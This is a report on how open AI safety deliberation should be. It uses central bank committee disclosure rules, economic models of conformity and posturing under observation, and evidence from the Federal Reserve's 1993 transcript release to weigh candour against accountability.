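# Should AI safety strategy be deliberated in public or behind closed doors?

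## What does it mean to deliberate in public or in private?

AI safety strategy is the set of choices that companies, researchers and governments make about how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, such as which systems to build, what to test them for, when to release them and what rules to write. People argue before they make these choices, and they disagree about how much of the argument outsiders should be able to follow. Deliberation is the exchange of reasons by which a group reaches a decision. A group can announce its decision publicly and still keep the deliberation private.

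Suppose a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general AI models, has a new model ready for release. In the last round of tests, the model gives a tester usable help with breaking into a water plant's control system. Six people meet to decide what to do. The head of safety wants to hold the model back for two months and retrain it. The head of product points out that a competitor will release something similar in three weeks. A security engineer thinks a filter on the model's answers would catch nearly all such requests. The head of safety doubts it would catch that many, and somebody asks who measured this. The chief executive decides to release the model with the filter.

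Outsiders might see very little of this. If the company announced only the decision, nobody outside would learn that there was a worrying test. If it also gave its reasons (the test exposed a weakness, the filter deals with it), a security researcher elsewhere could at least ask whether the filter works. If the six took a vote, the company could publish the count or how each person voted, and the researcher would learn that they were divided. From minutes, she could learn what the doubt was about and, if they included names, that the doubter was the person who knew the test best. A transcript released some years later would show whether anyone answered the doubt. Live access, the most open option, would let her hear the doubt while there was still time to object.

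Outcome transparency means letting outsiders see what a group decided and what happened as a result. Process transparency means letting them see what each person said or advised and how they voted. Published reasons fall between the two, because a company can write them after the meeting, and they may not be the reasons that persuaded anyone there.

### How three central banks do it

Central banks are a useful example because their committees meet in private to decide something that affects everybody, and because they have changed their disclosure rules at known dates. The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve, the Monetary Policy Committee for the Bank of England, and the Governing Council for the European Central Bank (ECB). The table gives their practices as of mid-2026. Most of the dates come from the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical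 materials*, a plan that the Bank of England (2014) adopted after an outside review, and an announcement by the ECB (2014).

| What outsiders get | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | ECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's vote | Yes, by name | Yes, by name | No |
| Summary of the discussion | After three weeks, since December 2004 | With the decision, since August 2015 | After four weeks, since January 2015 |
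| Each member's own reasons, by name | Not until the transcript | A paragraph each, since November 2025 | No |
| Transcript | After about five years, since the early 1990s | After eight years, for meetings since March 2015, without the opening discussion | No regular release |

These three can't be ranked on a single scale from closed to open. The Bank of England publishes its minutes sooner than the Federal Reserve but its transcripts later, and it leaves out part of the meeting that the Federal Reserve includes.

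Even announcing its decisions was once optional for the Federal Reserve, which first announced the outcome of a meeting in February 1994. A year later it promised to announce every change of policy immediately, and in January 2000 it committed to issuing a statement after every scheduled meeting, whether or not policy had changed. The Fed also chooses how much to explain in the statement. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh's gamble*, reported that the June 2026 statement, the first under the new chair Kevin Warsh, ran to 132 words, down from 341 in April, and left out any hint of the committee's next moves. The public learned the interest rate as promptly as before but learned less about the committee's thinking.

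A committee can also publish how each member voted without publishing who made which argument. In July 2026 the committee voted 9–3 to leave rates unchanged. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) name the three dissenters, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, who all wanted a rise of a quarter of a point, but attribute the arguments to "several participants", "a few participants" or "many participants". Since regional bank presidents without a vote that year also take part in the discussion, a reader cannot tell whether some of them sided with the dissenters. The Federal Reserve releases its participants' economic forecasts in stages. It publishes a summary at once and the individual forecasts after five years, with numbers in place of names. The key matching numbers to names comes out after ten years for forecasts from 2007 to 2015, and after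 five years for those since March 2016.

The Bank of England has gone further in attributing views by name. In November 2025, its committee voted 5–4 to hold its rate at 4%. The Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), published the day after the meeting ended, includes a signed paragraph from each of the nine members, which Reuters noted was a first for the bank. The paragraph by Andrew Bailey, the governor, shows that he found the case for inflation falling too low more convincing than the case for its staying too high, and voted with the majority only because he wanted more data first. But the members wrote these paragraphs for publication and do not respond to one another in them. The minutes of the discussion itself still refer to "some members" and "other members".

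A transcript may also leave out part of the argument. Under the timetable that the Bank of England drew up in 2014, its Monetary Policy Committee holds a deliberation meeting on a Thursday, a policy discussion the following Monday and a vote on the Wednesday. The bank transcribes the Monday and Wednesday sessions, but the Thursday meeting, where the real argument may take place, is unrecorded. This arrangement follows the outside review that Warsh wrote. Warsh (2014) recounts in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* that, before the review, the bank taped its meetings to check the minutes and deleted the tapes once the minutes were out. Making a record, keeping it and publishing it are therefore also separate decisions.

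The ECB publishes an account of its Governing Council's discussions without names or votes. In January 2015, 19 of the council's 25 members were governors of national central banks, and a published vote would let each country's newspapers check whether its governor had put the home economy first. According to Central Banking's *Should the ECB disclose governing council members' votes?*, some former officials defend anonymity because it lets governors speak freely and helps them reach consensus, while others think disclosure would reduce leaks and conflicting statements. Researchers who want the underlying papers must wait, because declassified documents become available in the archives when they are 30 years old, according to the ECB's *Access to documents*.

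Disclosure can also shrink. In May 1976 the Federal Reserve stopped producing its detailed memoranda of discussion, which it had been making public after about five years, though it sped up the release of its short public record that year. Warsh now wants to narrow the record again. In an interview described in Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026), he proposed taping and publishing only the final round, in which members explain their votes. He based his case partly on the transcripts' effect on debate, which economists have studied closely. In June 2026 he announced task forces whose remit includes the minutes, the transcripts and the press conference, according to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*. He expected their recommendations by the end of the year.

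### Who is listening

Deliberation behind closed doors can include many people besides the decision-makers. The attendance list for the Federal Reserve's July 2026 meeting includes more than seventy staff in addition to the policymakers, though its footnotes show that some attended for only one part of the agenda. A Treasury representative was present at the Bank of England's November 2025 meeting, and a member of the bank's board of directors observed one session to exercise oversight. The Bank of England also tells the chair of a parliamentary committee, in confidence, about emergency loans that it does not yet want to make public.

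The six people at the AI company could likewise open their argument to some audiences and not others. Their own staff could point out a test result that the meeting overlooked. The board could overrule the chief executive. An auditor could rerun the measurements on the filter, and a regulator with the legal power to do so could stop the release or impose a fine. The public has the largest stake but is usually the least able to check a technical claim. The choice of audience affects accountability, which is a duty to give reasons to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. A published transcript that nobody can act on provides less accountability than a confidential file given to a regulator. The audience that most inhibits a speaker may also be inside the company. An engineer might talk freely to an auditor but carefully in front of the chief executive.

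Another way to limit disclosure is to release what people said without identifying them. The best-known version is the Chatham House Rule, named after the policy institute in London. Participants may use whatever they hear, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else who took part. A meeting can adopt the Rule for one session only. If the head of safety described the water-plant test at a workshop under the Rule, another guest could write about the test the next day without mentioning her or her employer. The result resembles the ECB's account, but the ECB's membership is public, and the ECB publishes an official summary of the whole discussion. Under the Rule, participants may not reveal who else attended, and nobody has to report anything, so outsiders hear only what some participant chooses to pass on. In a small field, a distinctive argument can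 still identify the person who made it.

### Research, decisions and deliberation

People often conflate three kinds of publication when they argue about openness in AI. A company publishes research when it describes how it tested the model or how the filter works. It publishes a decision when it announces the release and the conditions attached. It publishes its deliberation, which is the subject of this report, when it lets outsiders see the argument between the head of safety, the head of product and the engineer.

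An organization can publish its research, its decisions and the arguments behind them independently of one another. When the Bank of England announced its November 2025 decision, it released a long report the same day with the supporting analysis, which committee members cite section by section in their signed paragraphs. The transcript of their discussion will be published eight years later, without the first session. An AI company could do the reverse, withholding a test method that would help an attacker while disclosing that two of its six decision-makers had opposed a release. Whether a company publishes its research therefore does not show whether it deliberates openly.

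### Where the arguments take place

People deliberate about AI safety strategy in three main settings: companies, the AI safety community and government advisory bodies. In companies, executives and boards decide, and their decisions affect customers, competitors and people who depend on services such as the water supply. The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, non-profit staff and funders who work on the risks of advanced AI. Nobody decides for the whole community. Funders choose what to pay for and researchers choose what to work on, and if they back the wrong approach, the harm falls mostly on people who have never heard of them. Government advisory bodies are panels that advise ministers or agencies. Officials decide, sometimes against the advice, and their decisions affect whole populations.

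The degrees of disclosure apply in all three settings, but the central banks' rules may not. A rate-setting committee meets on a published calendar, votes on one number and can see within a few years what happened to inflation. The six people at the company may never vote, and the safety community has no meeting at which to take minutes. A historian of monetary policy can tolerate a five-year wait for a transcript, but in AI several generations of models would come and go in that time, and the people who might have learned from the transcript would be working on something else.

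Candour is one of four considerations that bear on how open any of these deliberations should be. The Federal Reserve says the purpose of its five-year delay is to allow a "candid and free exchange of views" (*What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?*, 2017). The head of safety might not call the filter's figures doubtful if she expected her words to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

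Publishing deliberations poses a more serious risk from adversaries in AI than in central banking. Once the Federal Reserve has announced a rate, a speculator gains little from reading an old argument about it. An attacker who read the record of an AI company's meeting could learn that its safety filter misses certain requests, and could use that knowledge for as long as the filter remained in place. Publishing such a record would create an information hazard, which is a risk of harm from spreading true information.

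Accountability is a reason for disclosure, at least to someone. If the filter fails and the plant loses control of its pumps, it matters whether the chief executive had heard the objection and gone ahead anyway. An announcement of the release alone would not show whether this happened.

Error correction is a separate reason for disclosure, because it can work even when nobody is to blame. Somebody at the meeting asked who had measured the filter's success rate. If nobody had, an outsider with access to the discussion might find that out in an afternoon, before an attacker does.

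## Why would an audience change what people say?

At the meeting about the water-plant test, the head of safety doubted that the filter would catch enough requests. In front of an audience, she might keep the doubt to herself or overstate it. Economists have built models that predict both responses. Most of these models assume that participants have career concerns, meaning that they care what outsiders will conclude about their competence or loyalties. Outsiders can't see competence directly, so they infer it from what people say and how they vote. A speaker who knows this has a reason to say whatever a competent person would say.

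### Agreeing and disagreeing to look able

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, gave the classic account of the conformity effect, the tendency of observed participants to agree with the group or its leader. In their model, a manager may ignore good information of his own and copy another manager's investment. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in the lecture *Reputational Herding*, explains that smart managers each see part of the same truth while the rest see unrelated noise, so smart managers tend to agree. A manager who breaks with his predecessor and loses money therefore looks like someone who saw noise. If he copies his predecessor and both lose money, the market may conclude that both were smart but unlucky. He doesn't know whether he is smart, so he has little reason to risk disagreeing. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and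 Investment*, showed that, except in degenerate cases, managers in this model herd even if smart managers' information is no more alike than anyone else's.

Herding of this kind requires someone to speak first. In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2007) modelled a committee with no speaking order and still found pressure to agree. The committee considers a project that, on existing information, looks slightly worse than doing nothing. Able members' private views are always right, less able members' views are no better than a coin toss, and nobody knows which members are able. Two able members can't disagree, so a visible disagreement proves that at least one member isn't able. Once the committee has decided, even a member who lost the argument would therefore rather present a united front.

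The same reasoning can distort the decision itself when outsiders see only the decision. A two-member committee that follows the evidence adopts a project only if both members like it. Adoption therefore shows that they agreed, while rejection could mean that they agreed or that they split. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested this model in an experiment with 282 people in Rotterdam, setting the chance that a member was able at two in three. An outsider who expects honest decisions should then put that chance at 77% after an adoption and 61% after a rejection. A split committee that cares enough about its reputation will sometimes adopt a project that it should reject, so the pressure to agree can favour the bold choice over the conventional one. If outsiders take the release of an AI model to mean that its makers agreed it was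 safe, and a delay to mean that they disagreed, concern for reputation will push them towards release.

Evaluators in the experiment gave higher ratings to committees that adopted the project, but split committees didn't exploit this as the model predicted. Those whose pay depended on the ratings adopted the project no more often than those whose pay didn't. Renes and Visser also found that evaluators learned considerably more about members' ability when they saw the members' statements of confidence as well as the decision, although in theory those statements should have been uninformative.

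Experts who know how good they are may be tempted to contradict the consensus instead of conforming to it. *Anti-Herding and Strategic Consultation* (Levy, 2004) models a decision-maker of this sort. Able experts are more likely to have information strong enough to overturn what everybody already believes, so overturning it looks like a sign of ability, and weaker experts do it too often. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) reviews this literature and concludes that experts who don't know their own ability conform, while those who know it well may exaggerate. An audience strengthens either tendency.

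Both kinds of expert could be at the water-plant meeting. An engineer who has tested the filter knows roughly how far to trust her figures, and might overstate them to look confident. Hardly anyone has a long record of predicting what a new kind of AI system will do, so the conformity models are probably the better guide there.

### Loyalty and effort

Outsiders judge loyalty as well as competence. David Stasavage, in *Polarization and Publicity* (2007), modelled representatives who know more than their constituents about which policies would work. In private, a representative who learns that his constituents' favourite policy is bad can vote against it. In public, that vote makes him look disloyal, because a disloyal representative would have cast it too. So he supports their policy anyway. This is posturing, which means taking or keeping a position to impress an audience and not because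 the reasons support it. The constituents realise that he would have said the same thing whatever he had learned, so the debate gives them no reason to change their minds. A researcher known for campaigning to slow down AI would be in a similar position if she found evidence that a particular model was safe.

Whether this makes secrecy better depends on how far the members' own interests diverge from the public's. In *Public Versus Secret Voting in Committees*, Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2023) found that public voting leads to better decisions when members' biases are large and secret voting does better otherwise, and their experiment supported this. Similarly, Name-Correa and Yildirim (2019) found that an organization may do well to publish votes when members fear blame too little and to keep them secret when members fear it too much. Executives at an AI company may own shares that would rise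 if a model shipped on time, so nobody should assume their bias is small.

Restraining private interests is one half of the discipline effect. The other half is preparation. Bengt Holmström, in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), considered a manager whose results depend on ability, effort and luck. The market sees only the results, so working harder makes him look more able. Hansen and colleagues give the condition that determines his effort:

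g′(a) = Σ βˢ · h_ε / (h_t + s·h_ε), summed over future periods s = 1, 2, 3, …

The left side is the burden on him of a little more effort. On the right, β is the weight he puts on the next period relative to this one, h_ε measures how precisely his results reveal his ability, and h_t measures how much the market already knows about it. Letting outsiders see more raises h_ε, which raises every fraction in the sum, so he works harder. A long record raises h_t and weakens the effect. If the market already knows as much as one observation would reveal, the first fraction is 1/2, and if it knows as much as nine would reveal, the fraction is 1/10. Newcomers therefore have the most to gain from preparing well and are also the most tempted to conform. Hansen and colleagues found signs of both among junior members at the Federal Reserve.

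In *Information Acquisition and Transparency in Committees*, Gersbach and Hahn modeled the effort committee members put into informing themselves. They found that transparency initially improves decisions because members work harder to become informed. But transparency usually makes the members worse off, so their dislike of an audience is poor evidence that the audience does harm.

A committee may be able to get the extra effort from its members without meeting in public. Swank and Visser, in *Committees As Active Audiences*, compared members who want to impress each other with members who want to impress outsiders. The wish to impress colleagues was the stronger motive for preparing, and it grew stronger with the size of the committee, while the wish to impress outsiders provided no motive at all in a large one. But the wish to impress colleagues may also hinder discussion when existing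 information already favours one answer.

### Seeing the result and seeing the advice

Prat (2005) argued in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that an employer benefits from seeing the consequences of an expert's action, but that seeing the action itself can harm the employer.

His worked example can be adapted to AI safety. Suppose that half of all evaluators are good and half of all models are dangerous. A good evaluator always recognises a dangerous model, but she has only a 50% chance of judging a safe model correctly. A bad evaluator has a 50% chance of being right about any model. Nobody, including the evaluator herself, knows which kind she is.

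Suppose the employer sees each verdict, later learns the truth, and expects honest reports. If the model turns out to be safe, the employer will put the chance that the evaluator is good at one-half, whichever verdict she gave. If it turns out to be dangerous, the employer will put that chance at two-thirds if she said "dangerous" and at zero if she said "safe", because a good evaluator would never have missed it. Saying "dangerous" is never worse for her career, so every evaluator says it, even when her reading was "safe". The verdicts are then right half the time, and the employer learns nothing about who is good. If the employer instead finds out only whether the verdict was right, and not what it was, each evaluator does best by reporting her actual reading, and the verdicts are right five times in eight.

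The problem in this example is that an alarm reflects much better on an evaluator than an all-clear does. If good evaluators also recognised at least three-quarters of safe models, Prat's condition for honest reporting would hold, and the employer would gain by seeing the verdicts. He offers suggestive evidence from finance. Professional investors question US pension fund managers about their strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly look at annual returns, and in a 1992 comparison the pension funds did worse. That fits his theory, though the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

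Prat's distinction is similar but not identical to the one between outcome and process transparency. When an expert decides alone, the action is the decision itself, which outcome transparency would reveal. In a committee, the actions a member's career depends on are her advice and her vote, and a company can announce its decision without disclosing either.

In Prat's model, only the fear of failure deters advisers from conforming, so letting outsiders see advice is safer when they can also reliably see the results. He concludes that advice should stay private until the results are known. Central banks find out within a few years what happened to inflation. An AI company that withholds a model may never learn whether it was dangerous, and one that releases a model without incident can't easily tell whether the model was safe or the company was lucky. By Prat's reasoning, publishing individual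 advice early is therefore riskier in AI than in central banking.

Even showing an audience the results can make an expert's advice worse. In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden (2012) point out that an expert whose audience will learn the truth tries to be right as often as possible, which is the wrong aim if one mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model does fifty times as much harm as delaying a safe one. Delay is clearly better, but an expert who wants to be proved right will recommend release, because there is a nine-in-ten chance that the model is safe.

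### Public-spirited and crowd-pleasing reasons

All these models treat what people say as a signal about the speaker and largely leave out the quality of the argument, which political theorists have studied more closely. Jon Elster, in *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998), argued that a speaker who wants something for selfish reasons can't admit it in public and must present it as good for everyone. The speaker then has to stand by the principle he has invoked, even where it works against him, or people will see that he never meant it. Elster called this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". In a closed meeting, the head of product can say that a delay would lose customers to a competitor. Before an audience, he would need to argue that the release was safe or that it served the public, and somebody could then check the claim.

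Elster compared the convention that drafted the US constitution in Philadelphia in 1787, which met in secret, with the French assembly of 1789–91, which debated in front of public galleries. The delegates in Philadelphia bargained more openly over their interests, but they also reasoned better. The speakers in Paris tried to please the galleries and outdo each other. James Madison, a delegate in Philadelphia, later recalled that secrecy let delegates change their minds, whereas they would have felt bound to maintain positions they had taken in public. Another delegate, George Mason, called the secrecy "a proper precaution" (quoted in Prat) because outsiders might have misread unfinished proposals.

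*Behind Closed Doors* (Simone Chambers, 2004) explains how publicity can both raise and lower the standard of argument. Chambers wants reasons to appeal to the common good and to survive questioning. Behind closed doors, speakers may neglect the common good. In front of a mass audience they invoke it constantly, but their listeners can't answer back, so they flatter, simplify and look after their image, which Chambers calls "plebiscitary reason". Her argument suggests that the effect of publicity depends greatly on who is listening. The head of product would have a reason to get his facts right if a few outside security researchers could ask how the company tested the filter, but in front of a television audience he would have a reason to sound reassuring.

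### A committee of two

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018) combines discussion, voting and career concerns in one model. Two members must decide whether to keep the status quo or change it. Each option is equally likely to be right, and change requires both votes. Each member is an expert with probability q = 0.25. Experts know the right answer, while non-experts have a private signal that is right with probability 0.55. Members know whether they are experts. They announce their first answers simultaneously, discuss how good their information is, and vote. An observer then learns the right answer and estimates the chance that each member is an expert. Members care only about that estimate.

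Under secrecy, the observer learns only what the committee decided and whether it was right. The members share the credit or blame, so they tell each other everything. If either is an expert, the other defers, and the committee is right. The committee can be wrong only when both are non-experts, which has probability (1−q)² = 0.5625. Two non-experts follow their signals if they agree and choose at random if they conflict, so they are wrong 45% of the time. The error rate is therefore (1−q)² × 0.45 = 25.3%, whichever option is right.

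Under full transparency, the observer also sees the discussion and the individual votes. Nobody will admit to being a non-expert, so members can't tell whose answer deserves more weight. They also stop changing their answers. Take a non-expert who first said "keep" and then heard his colleague say "change". His own signal is right 55% of the time. His colleague has a 25% chance of being an expert, who is always right, so the colleague's answer is right with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 66.25%. Given both answers, the chance that change is right is 62%. But experts never need to switch, so if he switches, the observer will know he isn't one, even if the new answer is correct. If he sticks to "keep", there is a 38% chance that it proves right, and the observer will then put his chance of being an expert at 0.25/0.6625, or 38%. To keep that chance of being taken for an expert, he votes for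 the answer he thinks is wrong.

If both members vote for their first answers, change passes only when both answers favour it. When the status quo is right, the committee errs only if both members are non-experts with wrong signals, which has a probability of 0.5625 × 0.45² = 11.4%. When change is right, the committee errs unless both first answers are right, so the probability of error is 1 − 0.6625² = 56.1%. Averaged over the two cases, the error rate is 33.8%, compared with 25.3% under secrecy.

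Fehrler and Hughes also considered an intermediate rule under which the observer sees the votes but not the discussion. A non-expert can then defer to an expert without the observer noticing that he switched. They predicted that publishing only the votes would lead to the same error rates as secrecy.

### What happened in Zurich

An experiment in Zurich in May 2013 tested these predictions on 132 students. In each of 20 rounds, two students voted on whether a hidden jar was blue or red, with blue as the status quo. A third student acted as the observer. Experts saw a ball that matched the jar. Non-experts saw a ball drawn from a jar in which 11 of the 20 balls were the right colour. The two voters stated a colour, chatted on screen for 90 seconds and voted. Their pay depended on the observer's estimate, and the observer earned more for estimating accurately.

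| What the observer saw | Errors when the status quo was right (predicted) | Errors when change was right (predicted) | Errors overall (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3% (25.3%) | 25.8% (25.3%) | 27.0% (25.3%) |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% (25.3%) | 46.1% (25.3%) | 30.8% (25.3%) |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% (11.4%) | 50.7% (56.1%) | 33.3% (33.8%) |

The results for secrecy and full transparency were close to the predictions, but the results for publishing only the votes were far off. When change was the right choice, publishing only the votes raised the error rate by 20 percentage points, nearly as much as the 25 points from publishing everything.

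The 2015 version of *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* reports that both open regimes did significantly worse than secrecy when change was right (p < 0.001) and significantly better when the status quo was right (p = 0.023 for votes alone and 0.024 for full transparency). The two open regimes did not differ significantly in either case. The overall totals are much weaker evidence. The 6.3-point gap between secrecy and full transparency is only about 1.3 times its standard error, based on the errors printed in the paper, and luck could easily produce that. The experiment therefore shows that openness changed which mistakes the committees made, but not that it increased the total number.

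Publishing only the votes did damage because of how the experts behaved. Once observers could see individual votes, they rated each member on his own vote and ignored whether the committee had got it right, so an expert lost nothing by misleading his colleague. In the opening poll, 19% of experts lied about what they had seen and another 5% stayed silent, whereas under secrecy none did either. Fehrler and Hughes explain that experts gain if non-experts vote wrongly, because the experts then stand out. When an expert and a non-expert had conflicting signals and change was right, the committee never erred under secrecy, but it erred 23% of the time with published votes and 45% under full transparency.

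Under full transparency, the discussion itself deteriorated. About half of the members said in the chat whether they were experts, compared with 92% under secrecy. Of those who did so under transparency, 80% claimed to be experts, and half of those claims were lies. One student complained that the two of them couldn't both be experts every time, and the other answered that they might as well give up on the chat.

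Even so, the students were more honest than the model predicted. Under the model, no non-expert would vote against his first answer, but 31% did. Observers rated a member who began with the wrong answer and voted for the right one about 21 points lower, out of 100, than a member who had been right throughout. But switching cost a student only 0.65 Swiss francs on average, and a professional with a job to lose might be less willing to do it.

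Other features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to AI companies. Each committee consisted of two students, whose pay didn't depend on getting the decision right, whereas the head of safety presumably cares whether the water plant is attacked. Members were given their information, so being watched couldn't make them prepare harder, and the experiment left out the benefit of openness that Holmström described. Members also knew how good their information was. Fehrler and Hughes observe that in a model like Visser and Swank's, where members don't know their own ability, transparency does at least as well as secrecy, because a member who has already announced his view gains nothing by sticking to it in the vote.

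### Which mistake is worse?

Fehrler and Hughes subtitled a 2014 version of their paper "And Why That May Be A Good Thing". Stubborn members rarely reach the unanimity that change requires, so an open committee makes fewer wrong changes, and someone who is especially worried about wrong changes may prefer it. In the model, full transparency lowers the error rate by 13.9 percentage points when the status quo is right and raises it by 30.8 points when change is right. If the two cases are equally likely, openness is better only when a wrong change is more than 2.2 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. The error rates in the experiment give a threshold of about 2.

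In AI safety, the effect of an audience therefore depends on what happens if the members fail to agree. Suppose two people must both approve an AI model before a company can release it. By the theoretical model's figures, open deliberation cuts the chance that they release an unsafe model from 25% to 11%, but raises the chance that they hold back a safe one from 25% to 56%. If a bad release would do ten times as much harm as a needless delay, the company should prefer open deliberation. Now suppose the AI model is already in use and both must agree to withdraw it. Open deliberation then raises the chance of the more harmful mistake, leaving a dangerous model in use, from 25% to 56%.

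These figures depend on the unanimity rule and on members being able to talk before they vote. Levy found the reverse, that secrecy favours the status quo, in a model where members vote without discussion. At the water-plant meeting, the chief executive decides alone, so nobody else can block a release by refusing to agree. An audience could still do harm by making the other five defend their first answers and hide how sure they are. The chief executive would then hear five firm opinions and couldn't tell which came from the person who knew the test best.

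## What happened when the Federal Reserve's debates became public?

Until October 1993, most members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, believed staff erased the tapes of their meetings and kept no transcript. They then learned that staff had kept typed transcripts since 1976. The Federal Reserve began publishing the transcripts with a five-year delay, so economists can compare what the same people said before and after they knew outsiders would read it.

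### How the transcripts came out

*A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016) traces the transcripts to Arthur Burns, who chaired the Fed when it abolished its detailed memoranda of discussion in 1976. Burns told staff to keep the transcripts they used to draft the minutes, in case the Fed later had to write memoranda for those meetings. Stephen Axilrod, a senior official, later sought permission to destroy them, but after Watergate nobody would authorise it. The transcripts sat in four locked file drawers near the chair's office.

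By 1993 Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, wanted the Fed to videotape its meetings and release the tapes in as little as 60 days. On 13 October Greenspan (1993), then the Fed's chair, testified before that committee about bills that would have forced the Fed to disclose more. In testimony that year, which Hansen and colleagues quote, he said that participants in the Fed's meetings tried out half-formed ideas on one another and often changed their minds. He feared that if they had to worry about publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

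On a conference call on 15 October, Greenspan told the other members about the transcripts. The president of the Chicago Fed said he would have to rewrite his testimony to Congress. Edward Boehne, president of the Philadelphia Fed, wondered whether people would have spoken differently if they had known, and added, "who knows?"

In November 1993 the committee agreed to release its old transcripts with a five-year delay. According to Todd, it chose five years mainly because Greenspan and others thought this was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend against freedom-of-information requests. The committee also kept recording its meetings, since stopping then would have looked like a retreat into secrecy. It didn't adopt the same rule for future transcripts until February 1995, but Hansen and colleagues argue that members had assumed since November 1993 that these would be published.

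Economists call this a natural experiment because events outside the researchers' control changed one condition much as an experimenter might. Politicians forced the change, so it did not arise from the committee's dissatisfaction with its own debates. But it was not a complete surprise. Ten months earlier, Bernard (1992) had sent members *Chairman Greenspan's response to Mr. Gonzalez*, which contained Greenspan's reply to a proposal for publishing a literal record, and four members had found out about the transcripts before the October call. If those four were already speaking more carefully, the comparison would understate the effect of publication. When Hansen and colleagues excluded them, the estimated effects tended to grow.

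### Did members disagree less?

The committee's formal votes understate how much its members disagreed. Between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations that members voiced in discussion differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*). Under Greenspan, a meeting had two main rounds. Members first gave their prepared readings of the economy. Greenspan then opened the policy discussion with a proposal, and the others responded.

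In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) studied those responses at 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. They read the transcripts and recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate. Members voiced less dissent after 1993. In the working paper of the same title, Meade and Stasavage (2004) reported a similar change in what members said about the likely direction of future policy.

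Iaryczower and colleagues estimated the size of the drop using meetings from 1970 to 2008. They counted a member as disagreeing if the member's proposed rate was at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chair's. After allowing for staff economic forecasts, they found that disagreement fell by about ten percentage points, from 29%, among the Washington-based governors, but by only two to four points among the presidents of the regional banks.

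Comparing dissent before and after the debates became public is risky because the economy was changing too. The earlier years include the recession of 1990–91, and the later ones include a long recovery, when members may have had less to argue about. Members may also have begun to settle their differences before the recorded meeting. In their main comparison, which covered only the 19 members serving when the news broke, Hansen and colleagues found no average fall in dissent. They used a computer to estimate how likely a member was to be dissenting, based on the subjects that member talked about. A fall in dissent is therefore plausible, but its size depends on how researchers measure dissent.

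### Longer speeches, fewer questions

The way members spoke changed more clearly. Hansen and colleagues compared the four years before November 1993 with the four years after. In the policy round, the average member spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. The use of numbers rose by 45% in the policy round and by 53% in the round on the economy. Members gave longer, more scripted speeches and replied to each other less, much as Greenspan had feared. Todd also thinks even a casual reader will notice the more formal tone.

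Part of this change may have come from the editing. According to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts* page, staff lightly edited speakers' words from the 1994 meetings on. If they removed brief interruptions, the count of statements would fall even if the conversation stayed the same. Editing can't easily explain the extra numbers.

Woolley and Gardner, whom Hansen and colleagues cite for a similar decline in back-and-forth, also measured how often members used the language of reasoned argument. After controlling for other influences, they found that publication had no effect on it. Members used more of this language when they disagreed more often and took part more equally, and the leader made a large difference. So the members went on giving reasons, but counting reasoning words doesn't reveal whether they were answering each other's reasons or only giving scripted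 ones.

### What newcomers did

To separate the effect of publication from everything else that happened in the 1990s, Hansen and colleagues compared less experienced members with more experienced ones, who in career-concerns models have less to gain from impressing outsiders. A recession or a new fashion in economics should affect both groups in roughly the same way. Their equation is:

y_it = α_i + δ_t + η·E_it + φ·(T_t × E_it) + ε_it

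Here y_it is a measure of member i's speech at meeting t, such as the number of questions asked. The term α_i captures the member's own habits, δ_t captures anything that affected everyone at that meeting, and ε_it is unexplained variation. E_it is the member's years of work in the Federal Reserve system, η is the ordinary effect of one more year, and T_t is 0 before November 1993 and 1 afterwards. The coefficient of interest, φ, measures how the effect of an extra year's experience changed once members knew about the transcripts. It would be zero if publication made everybody ask one fewer question, and positive if newcomers cut back more than veterans.

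The last column of the table multiplies φ by 20 years, roughly the gap between the two main groups on the committee.

| What changed | Round | φ (p-value) | Newcomer compared with a member who has 20 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | Economy | −0.21 (p < 0.001) | 4.2 more |
| Numbers used | Policy | −0.081 (p = 0.017) | 1.6 more |
| Statements made | Policy | 0.082 (p = 0.010) | 1.6 fewer |
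| Questions asked | Policy | 0.026 (p = 0.016) | 0.5 fewer |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Policy | −0.0015 (p = 0.025) | 3 percentage points higher |

The newcomers seem to have prepared more thoroughly. Relative to their senior colleagues, they quoted more figures and raised a wider range of subjects in the round on the economy than before. In the policy round, where they had to respond to Greenspan's proposal, they spoke less often, kept to fewer subjects and were less likely to dissent. The same people showed both the discipline effect and the conformity effect at the same meetings.

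Both results are open to some doubt. The rise in conformity was small, at three percentage points. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded record of dissent instead, the difference between newcomers and veterans pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. They also repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, a false date for which a sound method should find little effect. It mostly found little, but the estimate for numbers in the first round was −0.16, not far from the −0.21 found for the actual date, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The evidence for extra preparation is therefore somewhat less certain than the p-value in the table suggests.

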